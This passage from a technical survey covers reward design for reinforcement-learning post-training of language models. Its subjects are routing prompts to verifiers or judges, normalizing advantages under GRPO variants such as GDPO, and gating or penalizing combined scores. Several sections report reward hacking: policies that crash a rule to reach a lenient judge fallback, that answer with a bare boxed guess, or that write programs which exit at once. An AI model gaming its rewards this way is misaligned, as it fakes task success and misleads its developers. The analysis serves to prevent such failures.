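- s_r, its weighted rubric score, where a judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0)
- s_g, a judge's overall mark out of ten, divided by ten

The reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the weight of the overall mark. If the prompt has no checkable constraint, as with the request for advice, s_c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. In this way the formula handles the routing as well as the weighting.

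Suppose Poem A has 14 lines, avoids the banned word and stays in the harbor, but some of its images are stock and its ending adds nothing. Poem B is much better but has 15 lines. The rubric gives weight 1 to staying in the harbor, 2 to specific images and 2 to the ending, and Poem B only partly meets the ending criterion.

| Score | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks (s_c) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
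| Rubric (s_r) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Overall mark (s_g) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Combined, α = 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Training would favor Poem A if it used only the code checks and Poem B if it used only the judge. With both sources, the ranking depends on the weights and flips when α falls below one third. Weng and colleagues steadily lower α during RL because they think an overall mark helps most early on, so a pair of poems like this could swap order partway through a run. They acknowledge that their formula does not handle severe disagreement between the sources any differently.

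### Routers that choose during training

DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance routed prompts by kind of task. Several systems from 2026 make the choice while training runs.

*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a reward router for agents that use tools. The router uses each task's metadata to decide whether rules, rubrics or both score the rollout. The rules check whether the output has the right structure and matches a reference answer exactly or approximately. The rubrics cover what matching cannot check, using some criteria shared by all tasks and others written for a single task. Both kinds of reward are either 0 or 1.

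One of the team's examples shows why an agent's task may need both a comparison with a reference answer and a rubric. The policy had to choose suppliers and happened to produce a plan that matched the best one. It claimed that the plan was optimal without having tried all the options or shown that it could rule any out. This rollout would pass a comparison with the reference plan, but a rubric could test whether the policy had supported its claim.

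If a rule fails to execute, the router calls a language-model judge to score the rollout instead, so the rollout still gets a usable reward. This fallback doesn't help when a rule runs normally but rejects a correct answer. It could also give the policy an incentive to crash the rule. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt are wrong, the rule gives three of them 0, and the fourth is so odd that it crashes the rule. If the judge is more lenient and gives it 1, its advantage is +1.73, and the policy becomes more likely to write output that crashes the rule. A developer would want to log how often each prompt reaches the fallback.

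The router's results also depend on the quality of the judge it calls. The team argues that average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because high accuracy on easy criteria such as format can hide failures on hard ones. It also checks how a judge's mistakes would change the advantages. If four rollouts deserve 1, 1, 0 and 0 and a judge gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5. Training would then make the good rollout scored 0.4 less likely and the bad one scored 0.6 more likely. The team scores judges on five such measures and sets a minimum for each.

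Agents trained with the whole system passed 37.11% of the hard tasks in the team's own benchmark, up from 9.16%. That gain also reflects supervised fine-tuning and a large set of new training environments, so it doesn't show how much the router contributed.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to build the set of rewards as well as choose from it. The set starts with one general preference model. For each prompt, the agent, which runs on GPT-5 by default, decides whether an existing reward tool fits. If none does, it can search Hugging Face for a specialized reward model, download it and wrap it as a tool, or it can plan up to five ways to check the task with code and write the best one in Python. New tools have to pass a check before they join the set.

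The agent wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran, and deployed 10 of the 21 reward models it found. The test only called each script on one made-up example and confirmed that it returned a number, which doesn't show that the number was right. The agent also relies on the descriptions on model pages, and Feng and colleagues note that a misleading page could deceive it. It used the general preference model when it found no specialized one, mostly for writing essays or filling gaps in them.

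In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), an Alibaba team, let the judge itself choose what to use in scoring each prompt. The judge follows a written procedure and consults only what it needs from a fixed bank of rubrics, reference answers, checklists and verifiers. It records the evidence for each criterion, and a simple function then turns its decision into a reward. The team reports that this method beat ordinary judges on reward benchmarks and in RL, and that the gain did not come merely from giving the judge more material.

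Choosing sources this late is risky because GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, and the comparison is fair only if they all face the same standard. A judge that picks its evidence separately for each response might run a verifier on one rollout and only read a checklist for the next, so the difference in their rewards would partly reflect how they were checked. Weng and colleagues make a similar argument for writing the rubric and code before any rollouts exist. Their approach is less flexible, since a rubric written in advance cannot cover every unusual response.

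### What a misrouted prompt costs

Feng and colleagues measured routing directly, though without training a model. They took about 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. For each item, the router chose one of 50 reward models to score the responses, and the router passed if that model clearly favored the good response.

| How the reward model was chosen | All items | Precise instructions |
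|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.4% | 40.5% |
| The best single model every time | 87.2% | 57.1% |
| By GPT-5.1, for each item | 90.4% | 66.7% |
| Best possible choice for each item | 93.5% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.1's choices scored 12 points higher than random choices, but few developers would route at random. Always using the best model is a more realistic alternative, and routing beat it by about 3 points, or roughly 13 items. The gap was wider on mathematics (about 11 points) and on precise instructions (about 10), although there were only about 40 items of each. Averaging the scores of all 50 models did much worse than any of these methods, at 51.5%.

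They also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mix of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. The table gives some of the results, but its averages cover all the tests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1: average | Llama 3.1: GSM8K | Qwen3: average | Qwen3: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
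| One preference model (Skywork-Llama) | 23.5 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 as the judge | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 |
| Fixed routing designed by people | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 |

Sending every prompt to one preference model was the worst mistake in the table. Qwen3 scored zero on GSM8K because of its answer format, not because it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. GSM8K prompts asked for four hash marks before the answer, while prompts from another mathematics set asked for a box. The preference model did not distinguish between the two formats, so the policy learned to use boxes everywhere, and the GSM8K test marked every answer wrong. Two other preference models led to the same result. A numerical check on the GSM8K prompts would have withheld the reward from boxed answers.

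Sensible routing did not guarantee a gain either. The fixed scheme sent mathematics to an exact numerical check, code to tests and conversation to the preference model. For translation, it averaged a word-overlap measure with a specialized reward model. Llama's GSM8K score still fell by 18 points. Feng and colleagues attribute RLAR's advantage over this scheme to extra test cases and stricter checks of mathematical formatting. If so, part of the benefit came from better verifiers rather than better routing.

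Using GPT-5 to score every prompt, without any routing, came within 2 points of RLAR on both averages. A strong enough judge therefore makes routing less important for quality, but the GPT-5 run used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours, compared with 23.7 million and 72 for RLAR, which can reuse tools it already has.

The most direct evidence that misrouting harms training comes from RLAR. When Feng and colleagues replaced its selector with a random choice among the finished tools, the trained models did worse on almost every test. Learned reward models received 96.4% of the scoring calls, although mathematics and code made up about half of the training data. Unless the calls were very unevenly spread, the agent must have sent many checkable prompts to learned models. This is hard to reconcile with the clear drop in mathematics and coding results when the code-written tools were removed.

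Weng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 13,000 prompts and changed only the reward.

| Reward | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Harder instructions (IFBench) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Preference model alone | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
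| Rubric, overall mark and code checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of leaving checkable constraints to a judge, which lowered scores by 3.5 points on IFEval, 2 on IFBench and about 1 on writing. Relying on the preference model alone lowered the IFEval score by 13 points but the writing score by less than 1, so a developer who tested only writing would hardly have noticed the mistake.

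## Bringing pass-or-fail checks and continuous scores to one scale

After routing, one batch may contain passes worth 1, preference scores from −3 to 5, and rubric marks out of 25. If each prompt has a single source of reward, these scales can determine how much a poem changes the policy compared with a mathematics problem. If two sources score the same response, the scales can determine which source counts for more. A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

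ByteDance avoided some of this with Seed1.5-VL by keeping both of its rewards between 0 and 1. Most developers have to rescale something.

### Dividing by each group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward source's range has no effect on prompts that only that source scores. This is convenient when a batch mixes prompts scored by different sources.

But the division also removes information about how large the differences were. Suppose a preference model gives four replies to the request for advice scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means people would prefer a higher-scoring reply only 50.5% of the time. The advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for a mathematics problem with two right answers and two wrong ones, so the policy gets an equally strong push in both cases.

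*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on RL for agents, derives that with the division, the noise in a prompt's gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. If the rewards' standard deviation halves and nothing else changes, the bound rises fourfold.

Replacing scores with ranks doesn't help, because it discards how far apart the scores are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that keeps only the order of the scores within a group, on the grounds that preference models learn from comparisons and their raw numbers mean little. But the Bradley-Terry loss gives meaning to the gap between two scores for the same prompt, even if real preference models are poorly calibrated. With ranks, four nearly identical replies get the same spread of advantages as four very different ones.

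### Subtracting only the mean

An alternative is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this under the name Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which had made the penalty on each token smaller in long wrong answers than in short ones.

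One objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives more weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. When nearly all the rollouts for a problem pass, or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, gives an example in which seven of eight rollouts pass. The one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.88 without it.

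For 0/1 rewards and large groups, the effect has an exact form. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if the policy solves a problem with probability p, Dr. GRPO maximizes p itself, while GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p. The weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in p is the derivative of that expression,

1 / √( p(1 − p) )

which is 2 when p is 0.5, about 4.6 when p is 0.05 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Dr. GRPO's weight is always 1. Both objectives reach their maximum when the policy solves everything, so they differ only in which problems they favor along the way. A developer may well want extra weight on hard problems, but GRPO gives the same extra weight to problems that the policy almost always solves.

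Dropping the division also shrinks advantages, by up to nearly threefold for groups of 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Any KL penalty in the training objective then counts for more relative to the reward.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how a mean-only method works in a general RL stage. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), training minimizes

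loss = average of [ r_i − r̄ − τ · log( π(y_i) / π_old(y_i) ) ]²

where r_i is the reward of response y_i, r̄ is the mean reward of the responses to that prompt, π_old is the policy that sampled them, and τ limits how far the policy moves. The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals (r_i − r̄)/τ, so each reward sets a target for how much likelier its response should become. At the start of an update the logarithm is zero, and the push on each response is proportional to r_i − r̄, as in Dr. GRPO. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that Kimi K1.5 used the same mean baseline. The baseline introduces some bias, but under one of the paper's assumptions it makes the objective convex, which rules out bad local minima.

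With τ = 1, for example, a pass in an evenly split group should become 1.65 times as likely. A reply that scores 0.01 above its group's mean should become only 1.01 times as likely, so trivial differences now have trivial effects. But a poem that scores 1.98 above its group's mean should become about 7 times as likely, because the preference model's wide range gives it unintended extra weight.

| Task and rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
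|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Advice: 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.01, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 |
| Poem: 2.1, 3.4, −0.5, 0.7 | +0.46, +1.35, −1.31, −0.49 | +0.68, +1.98, −1.93, −0.73 |
| Research report, marked out of 25: 20, 18, 18, 16 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +2, 0, 0, −2 |

Moonshot used this one objective both for checkable tasks and for tasks on which the model judged its own answers. The scores from these self-judgments therefore help determine how much weight creative writing gets relative to mathematics.

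### Measuring the spread over the whole batch

Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that RL systems usually normalize advantages over a whole batch rather than for each question. In a mixed batch, a single standard deviation for all rewards would leave the poem ahead of the mathematics problem, because it would divide both by the same number. A separate standard deviation for each source works better. If a preference model's scores typically vary by a point or more across the batch, a gap of 0.02 stays small, and both sources still have advantages of similar size overall.

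Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, normalize each reward this way, but they subtract the batch's mean instead of the prompt's. If a batch consists of an easy problem that all four rollouts pass and a hard one that all four fail, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The easy problem's rollouts then all get +1 and the hard problem's all get −1, although the rollouts within each group did equally well. The resulting updates cancel out over many samples, but they add noise. A developer can avoid them by subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by that reward's spread across the batch.

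### Two scores for one response

The calculation changes when two sources score the same response. Suppose four responses to one prompt, A to D, each get a reward from a verifier and a score from a preference model. A and D are correct. B is wrong, but the preference model scores it highest.

One method adds the verifier reward and the preference score, then applies GRPO's formula to the totals, which here have a mean of 1.925 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The other method normalizes each source separately and then adds the two advantages. The verifier rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the preference scores have a mean of 1.425 and a standard deviation of 1.47.

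| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference score | 2.1 | 3.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.4 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| **Advantage if added first** | **+0.76** | **+0.96** | **−1.57** | **−0.15** |
| Verifier's advantage | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Preference advantage | +0.46 | +1.35 | −1.31 | −0.49 |
| **Advantage if normalized first** | **+1.46** | **+0.35** | **−2.31** | **+0.51** |

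If the developer adds the scores before normalizing them, the wrong answer B gains the most and the correct answer D becomes less likely, because the preference scores are more spread out than the verifier's. This ranks the answers the same way as normalizing first and then giving the preference score 2.9 times the verifier's weight, since the spread of the preference scores (1.47) is 2.9 times that of the verifier's scores (0.5).

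Normalizing first puts D above B, but B still gets a positive advantage, so training still makes a wrong answer more likely. In this group, a verifier weight above 1.35 prevents that. With a weight of 2, the advantages are +2.46, −0.65, −3.31 and +1.51.

A developer could instead keep adding first and make a pass worth more. With a pass worth 10, as in Tülu 3, the advantages become +1.09, −0.58, −1.34 and +0.82. But the right value depends on how widely the preference scores vary, which can change from prompt to prompt and during training. (Bounding the preference score so that it cannot outweigh the verifier gives a different result for the same four responses, as the next section shows.)

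### GDPO

The best-known version of normalizing first is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in *GDPO* (January 2026). *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed a related idea, reweighting rewards by their variance, after finding that GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the others.

For reward k and rollout i, GDPO computes

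A_ik = (r_ik − mean_k) / std_k

over the group, then adds the results with weights w_k,

S_i = w_1 A_i1 + … + w_n A_in

and finally normalizes S over the whole batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every group's S already averages zero, so in practice the last step only divides. It keeps advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, and Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

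*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, as a side effect, this last step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M) when there is a single reward and M of the B groups are not tied. If three quarters of the groups tie, the advantages in the remaining groups double.

The batch step also doesn't equalize the size of advantages across prompts with different numbers of rewards. In the A–D example, S has a standard deviation of 1.40, while for a prompt with only one reward the standard deviation is 1. The batch step divides both by the same number, so a prompt with two unrelated rewards gets advantages about 40% larger. A developer would need to correct for this in a general RL stage, where a poem may have a line check and a preference score but a mathematics problem only a verifier.

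#### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues' main argument against adding first is that it gives different outcomes the same advantage. Take two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives −1 and +1 in either case, while GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first and −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step. (Their own figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the sample standard deviation.)

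*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, gives a short proof that GRPO assigns the same advantage to any two sets of scores with the same weighted total, because it uses only that total. The proof holds for rewards of any kind. In the A–D example, a wrong answer with a preference score of 3.1 could replace A without changing any of the advantages.

One of Liu, Dong and colleagues' examples is incorrect, however. Three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so each has a total of 1, and they write that GDPO would give these rollouts nonzero advantages. But each reward is 1 minus the other, so the normalized rewards are exact opposites, and with equal weights they cancel and GDPO also gives zero.

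#### NVIDIA's experiments

For tool calling, the team trained two small Qwen2.5 models five times each, with four rollouts per prompt. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the right format. For mathematics, the team used 16 rollouts per problem and two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

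| Model and test | Measure | Before RL | Added first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool calling | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
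| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalizing them, but neither method recovered the accuracy the model had before RL. The policy learned to keep to the length limit within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell during that time. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is a little too strong.

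On coding problems with two rewards, GDPO passed more tests, for example 48.4% against 45.1% on the TACO set. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO's responses were shorter and had fewer bugs.

The team also tried adding the rewards and subtracting only the mean, as Dr. GRPO does and, they note, DeepSeek-V3.2 does too. On tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. The wide range of the correctness reward can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO added the same two rewards and reached 76.3%. The likely reason is that when four rollouts are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division turns that difference into full-sized advantages. Without the division, the advantages are at most 0.75 in size, while a group that differs in correctness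 can produce advantages of 3 or more. Amplifying a small difference does harm when a preference model's scores differ by 0.02, but it was useful here because the rollouts really did differ in format.

Even after normalization, adjusting the reward weights gave only loose control over the model's behavior. When the team cut the weight of the length reward on the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses moved by no more than 1.3 points under either method. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. A policy can still favor an easy reward at half weight because it quickly learns to earn it.

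### Replies to GDPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls GDPO essential when rewards have very different scales. Later comparisons are much less favorable to it. In *DVAO*, a paper from Alibaba Cloud, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for length (in mathematics) or format (in tool use). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

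| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | Tools, Qwen2.5 3B | Tools, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 25.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Add first | 39.0 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Normalize first, no batch step | 38.8 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 | 52.7 | 60.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 63.0 |

In mathematics, GDPO left both models far less accurate than before training, while at least 98% of their responses met the length limit. Normalizing first can't explain this on its own, since the method in the row above GDPO does that too and, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, differs only in lacking the batch step. That step seems to have made the mathematics runs fail and kept the larger tool-use run from failing. Effects this large in opposite directions look more like unstable training than a property of the formula. The mathematics runs also differed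 from NVIDIA's in starting from base models that had had no post-training.

DVAO itself weights each normalized reward by its standard deviation in the group. The standard deviations then cancel, and what remains is

(total − mean total) / Σ w_k std_k

where the total is the weighted sum of the raw rewards. Within a group, this gives the same order as adding first. For A to D the advantages are +0.60, +0.75, −1.23 and −0.11, so the wrong answer still leads. Jiang and colleagues treat a large spread as a sign of a strong learning signal, which is reasonable for their rewards because all of them run from 0 to 1. It would be wrong for a preference score that varies widely only because of its units.

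*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) also keeps the total in the numerator and changes only the denominator. In its example with three rewards, one supplies 91% of the variance in GRPO's denominator because its numbers are larger. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between the rewards, which has no units. For A to D this gives +0.84, +1.05, −1.73 and −0.16, so B again ranks first. With a single reward the denominator is 1, so the formula reduces to Dr. GRPO's, with its hidden extra weight on rewards with wide ranges.

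The comparison used code tasks, seven rewards and four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Adding the rewards first and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. CorrGRPO beat both at every size, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than adding first. It ranks the rollouts in a group exactly as adding first does, so its gains must come from how strongly it weights different prompts.

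Olaleye and colleagues identify a weakness in GDPO that matters more for general RL. On each prompt, GDPO in effect weights reward k by w_k divided by that reward's standard deviation, so a reward that hardly varies counts for more. This effect can be large with continuous scores. It is slight with 0/1 rewards and four rollouts, because the standard deviation then has only two possible nonzero values, which are close together.

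Suppose answers A to D had preference scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Adding first gives advantages of +1.00, −0.98, −1.02 and +1.00, almost the same as using the verifier alone. Normalizing first gives +1.00, +0.41, −2.41 and +1.00, so a lead of 0.01 gives the wrong answer B a positive advantage. Adding first is clearly better here, although it was worse for the original scores. Dividing the preference scores by their usual spread across the batch would handle both cases more sensibly than either method, though the verifier would still need more weight to handle B in the original example.

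Olaleye and colleagues also point out that rewards that rise and fall together have more influence than their weights alone would give them. For example, if a preference model tends to score correct answers higher, adding it to a verifier rewards correctness twice. In their tool-calling runs, this overlap made up 34% of the variance of the summed advantage with two related rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

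Mathematically removing the overlap between rewards before adding them raised the training reward by almost 4% over GDPO in runs with three and four rewards, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. In a mathematics run where two rewards were nearly identical, the method made the smaller weight negative. The policy then learned to break the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight turns negative whenever the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55.

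*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards. Rescaling sets how much each reward counts, but if rewards for brevity and thoroughness pull the policy in opposite directions, their gradients still interfere.

### Stretching a check to match a rubric

Some developers put scores on one scale by hand. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts what an environment such as a terminal or a search engine will return after an agent acts. A judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is the average mark times 5, giving a range of 5 to 25. Part of the data also has a verifier that returns 0 or 1, which the team rescaled to 0 or 25 to match. The team then combined rubric and verifier in a 9 to 1 ratio.

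The ratio could describe the weights on two scores for one response, or the shares of prompts that each source handles. If it describes weights, the stretching matters a great deal. Suppose four predictions have rubric rewards of 20, 18, 18 and 16, and two of them pass the verifier. The rubric's standard deviation is 1.41, or 1.27 after multiplying by 0.9. The verifier's is 12.5, or 1.25 after multiplying by 0.1. The two sources have almost equal influence on this group despite the 9 to 1 ratio, because the verifier's scores vary much more within the same range. Without the stretching, the verifier's weighted standard deviation would have been 0.05, too small to matter.

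If the ratio instead describes shares of prompts, and the training code divides by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the stretching has no effect.

The scale could also have an unintended effect when the judge fails to return a valid mark, because the reward is then 0, below the lowest valid reward of 5. Suppose the rewards in a group are 20, 18, 16 and 0, where the 0 is from a judge failure. GRPO's formula gives advantages of +0.82, +0.57, +0.32 and −1.70. The weakest valid prediction gets a positive advantage, and the policy learns to avoid a response that may have been good. Leaving the failed rollout out of the group would change the other advantages to +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

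A developer can also narrow the gap by replacing the pass-or-fail check with a graded one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. They compared an exact-match reward of 0 or 1 with two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. With exact match, all five rollouts in a group often get the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. At the same point in training, exact match gave the worst results with all three random seeds, even when the results were scored by exact match.

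The result may not carry over to larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which partial credit for word overlap did worse than exact match. This was because the policy trained with partial credit stopped giving final answers until the researchers added a penalty.

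## Adding scores, gating them, or using one to break ties

After putting two scores on one scale, a developer still has to decide whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other. In the last section's example, answer B was wrong, but its high preference score gave it a positive advantage whether the developer added the raw scores or normalized them first. A developer who never wants to reinforce an answer like B can keep raising the verifier's weight or change the rule that combines the scores.

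### What a weighted sum lets the policy trade

A weighted sum lets a higher preference score make up for a wrong answer at a fixed rate. If passing the verifier adds w_v to the reward and each point of preference score adds w_p, a wrong answer outranks a correct one whenever its preference score is more than w_v/w_p points higher. With equal weights, a one-point advantage in style offsets a wrong answer.

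The exchange is worse than it looks when style is easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze a policy that chooses between two ways of answering. One aims at an easy reward, such as staying under 200 tokens, and always earns it. The other aims at a correct answer and succeeds with probability ρ. Setting aside the cases in which either approach would earn both rewards, the expected rewards are

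easy approach: w_easy
hard approach: ρ · w_correct

Li and colleagues prove that when the weights are equal and ρ is below 1, GRPO with sampling noise averaged out converges on the easy approach, even if the policy starts out mostly using the hard one.

The same two expressions imply that correctness must be worth more than 1/ρ times as much as the easy reward. This threshold is 5 times for a problem the policy solves one time in five, and 20 times for one it solves one time in twenty. It grows without limit as successes get rarer, so no fixed weight is enough for every problem.

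This account matches their training runs on mathematics and programming, which used Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The total reward kept rising while correctness collapsed. For example, a model rewarded for correctness plus brevity was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. It answered with only a boxed 1, but the correct answer is 4. Models trained with a reward for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately. Lowering the weight of the easy reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

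Equal weights did well, however, on a different task. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, under 48 configurations. The reward averaged three scores, for following the notation's rules, being easy to read and matching the description. Equal weights beat every 3:1:1 weighting. Giving one quality extra weight didn't improve it, and sometimes the model ended up producing only a narrow range of poor diagrams. Equal weights probably worked here because only diagrams that passed a validity check received quality scores, so the model had no trivial way to earn one of the three scores while failing the task.

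A weighted sum can also fail because one of its scores is faulty. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that produce slides and interactive teaching pages. The reward for a slide is 0.6 times a judge's score for content plus 0.4 times a rule-based score for layout, both from 0 to 5. For a while, a bug in the rules left the layout score too weak to guide training. At the worst point, the content score had risen by 0.46 points, the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had badly broken layouts. After the team fixed the bug, both scores rose together with the same weights.

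### Gates

A gate lets style count only if the response passes the verifier. In its simplest form the reward is

v · (1 + w · s)

where v is the verifier's 0 or 1, s is the style score and w is its weight. A wrong answer earns nothing however good it sounds, and a correct answer earns more if it also reads well. The policy can no longer trade correctness for style.

Li and colleagues use a gate of this kind. The easy approach now earns nothing, except in the cases that earn both rewards either way, so the hard approach is better whenever ρ is above zero, for any positive w. With a reward for brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when the rewards were gated and 22.0% when they were added. The gated model's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. *VeriGate* (2026), which scores the steps of a solution, likewise found that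 adding the verifier's reward to every step worked less well than using the verifier as a gate.

The developer has to shift or squash the raw preference scores so that the style score never goes below zero. Otherwise, if w is 1, a correct answer with a raw score of −1.5 gets a reward of −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer.

A gate also gives no protection once every response has passed. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an example using GDPO's separate normalization. In one group, all eight responses are correct, but one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest, and its summed score is −2.47. In another group, four responses are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, and each wrong response gets −1.87. The correct response that is slightly too long is therefore pushed down more than a wrong one.

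Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task's main reward gated a length reward, and on writing tasks it also gated a preference score. Near the end of training, every rollout was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used in updates, so only the length reward distinguished the rollouts in those groups. Removing all the gated rewards raised mathematics scores by 7.9 points but lowered writing scores by 5.3.

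Their remedy changes each gated score as little as possible while meeting two conditions. A response with a higher main reward can't get a lower gated score, and all responses with a perfect main reward get the same gated score. They report better average results with this method than with seven others or with no gated rewards. In mathematics, though, the second condition gives every correct answer the same length reward, which defeats most of that reward's purpose.

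*CogEvol* originally rewarded interactive pages using judges' scores of screenshots, which didn't measure whether the pages worked. A training run with many games lowered the quality of games by 12.1 points. The team then added a gate for pages that fail outright and a program that operates each page's controls. Retraining from the same checkpoint on the same data raised the games score by 5.8 points instead. Because the team made both changes at once, the result doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of measuring whether the games worked.

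### Penalties

A penalty lowers an answer's reward for one particular fault, and the strictest kind is a veto. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese developer StepFun that reads images and text. A generative reward model scores its open-ended answers, but the reward becomes zero if a check finds an invented reference or link. Advice about leaving a job would therefore earn no reward if it cited a nonexistent study, even if the study might impress the reader and the rest of the answer was helpful. StepFun also penalizes answers that are in the wrong language or express unjustified certainty.

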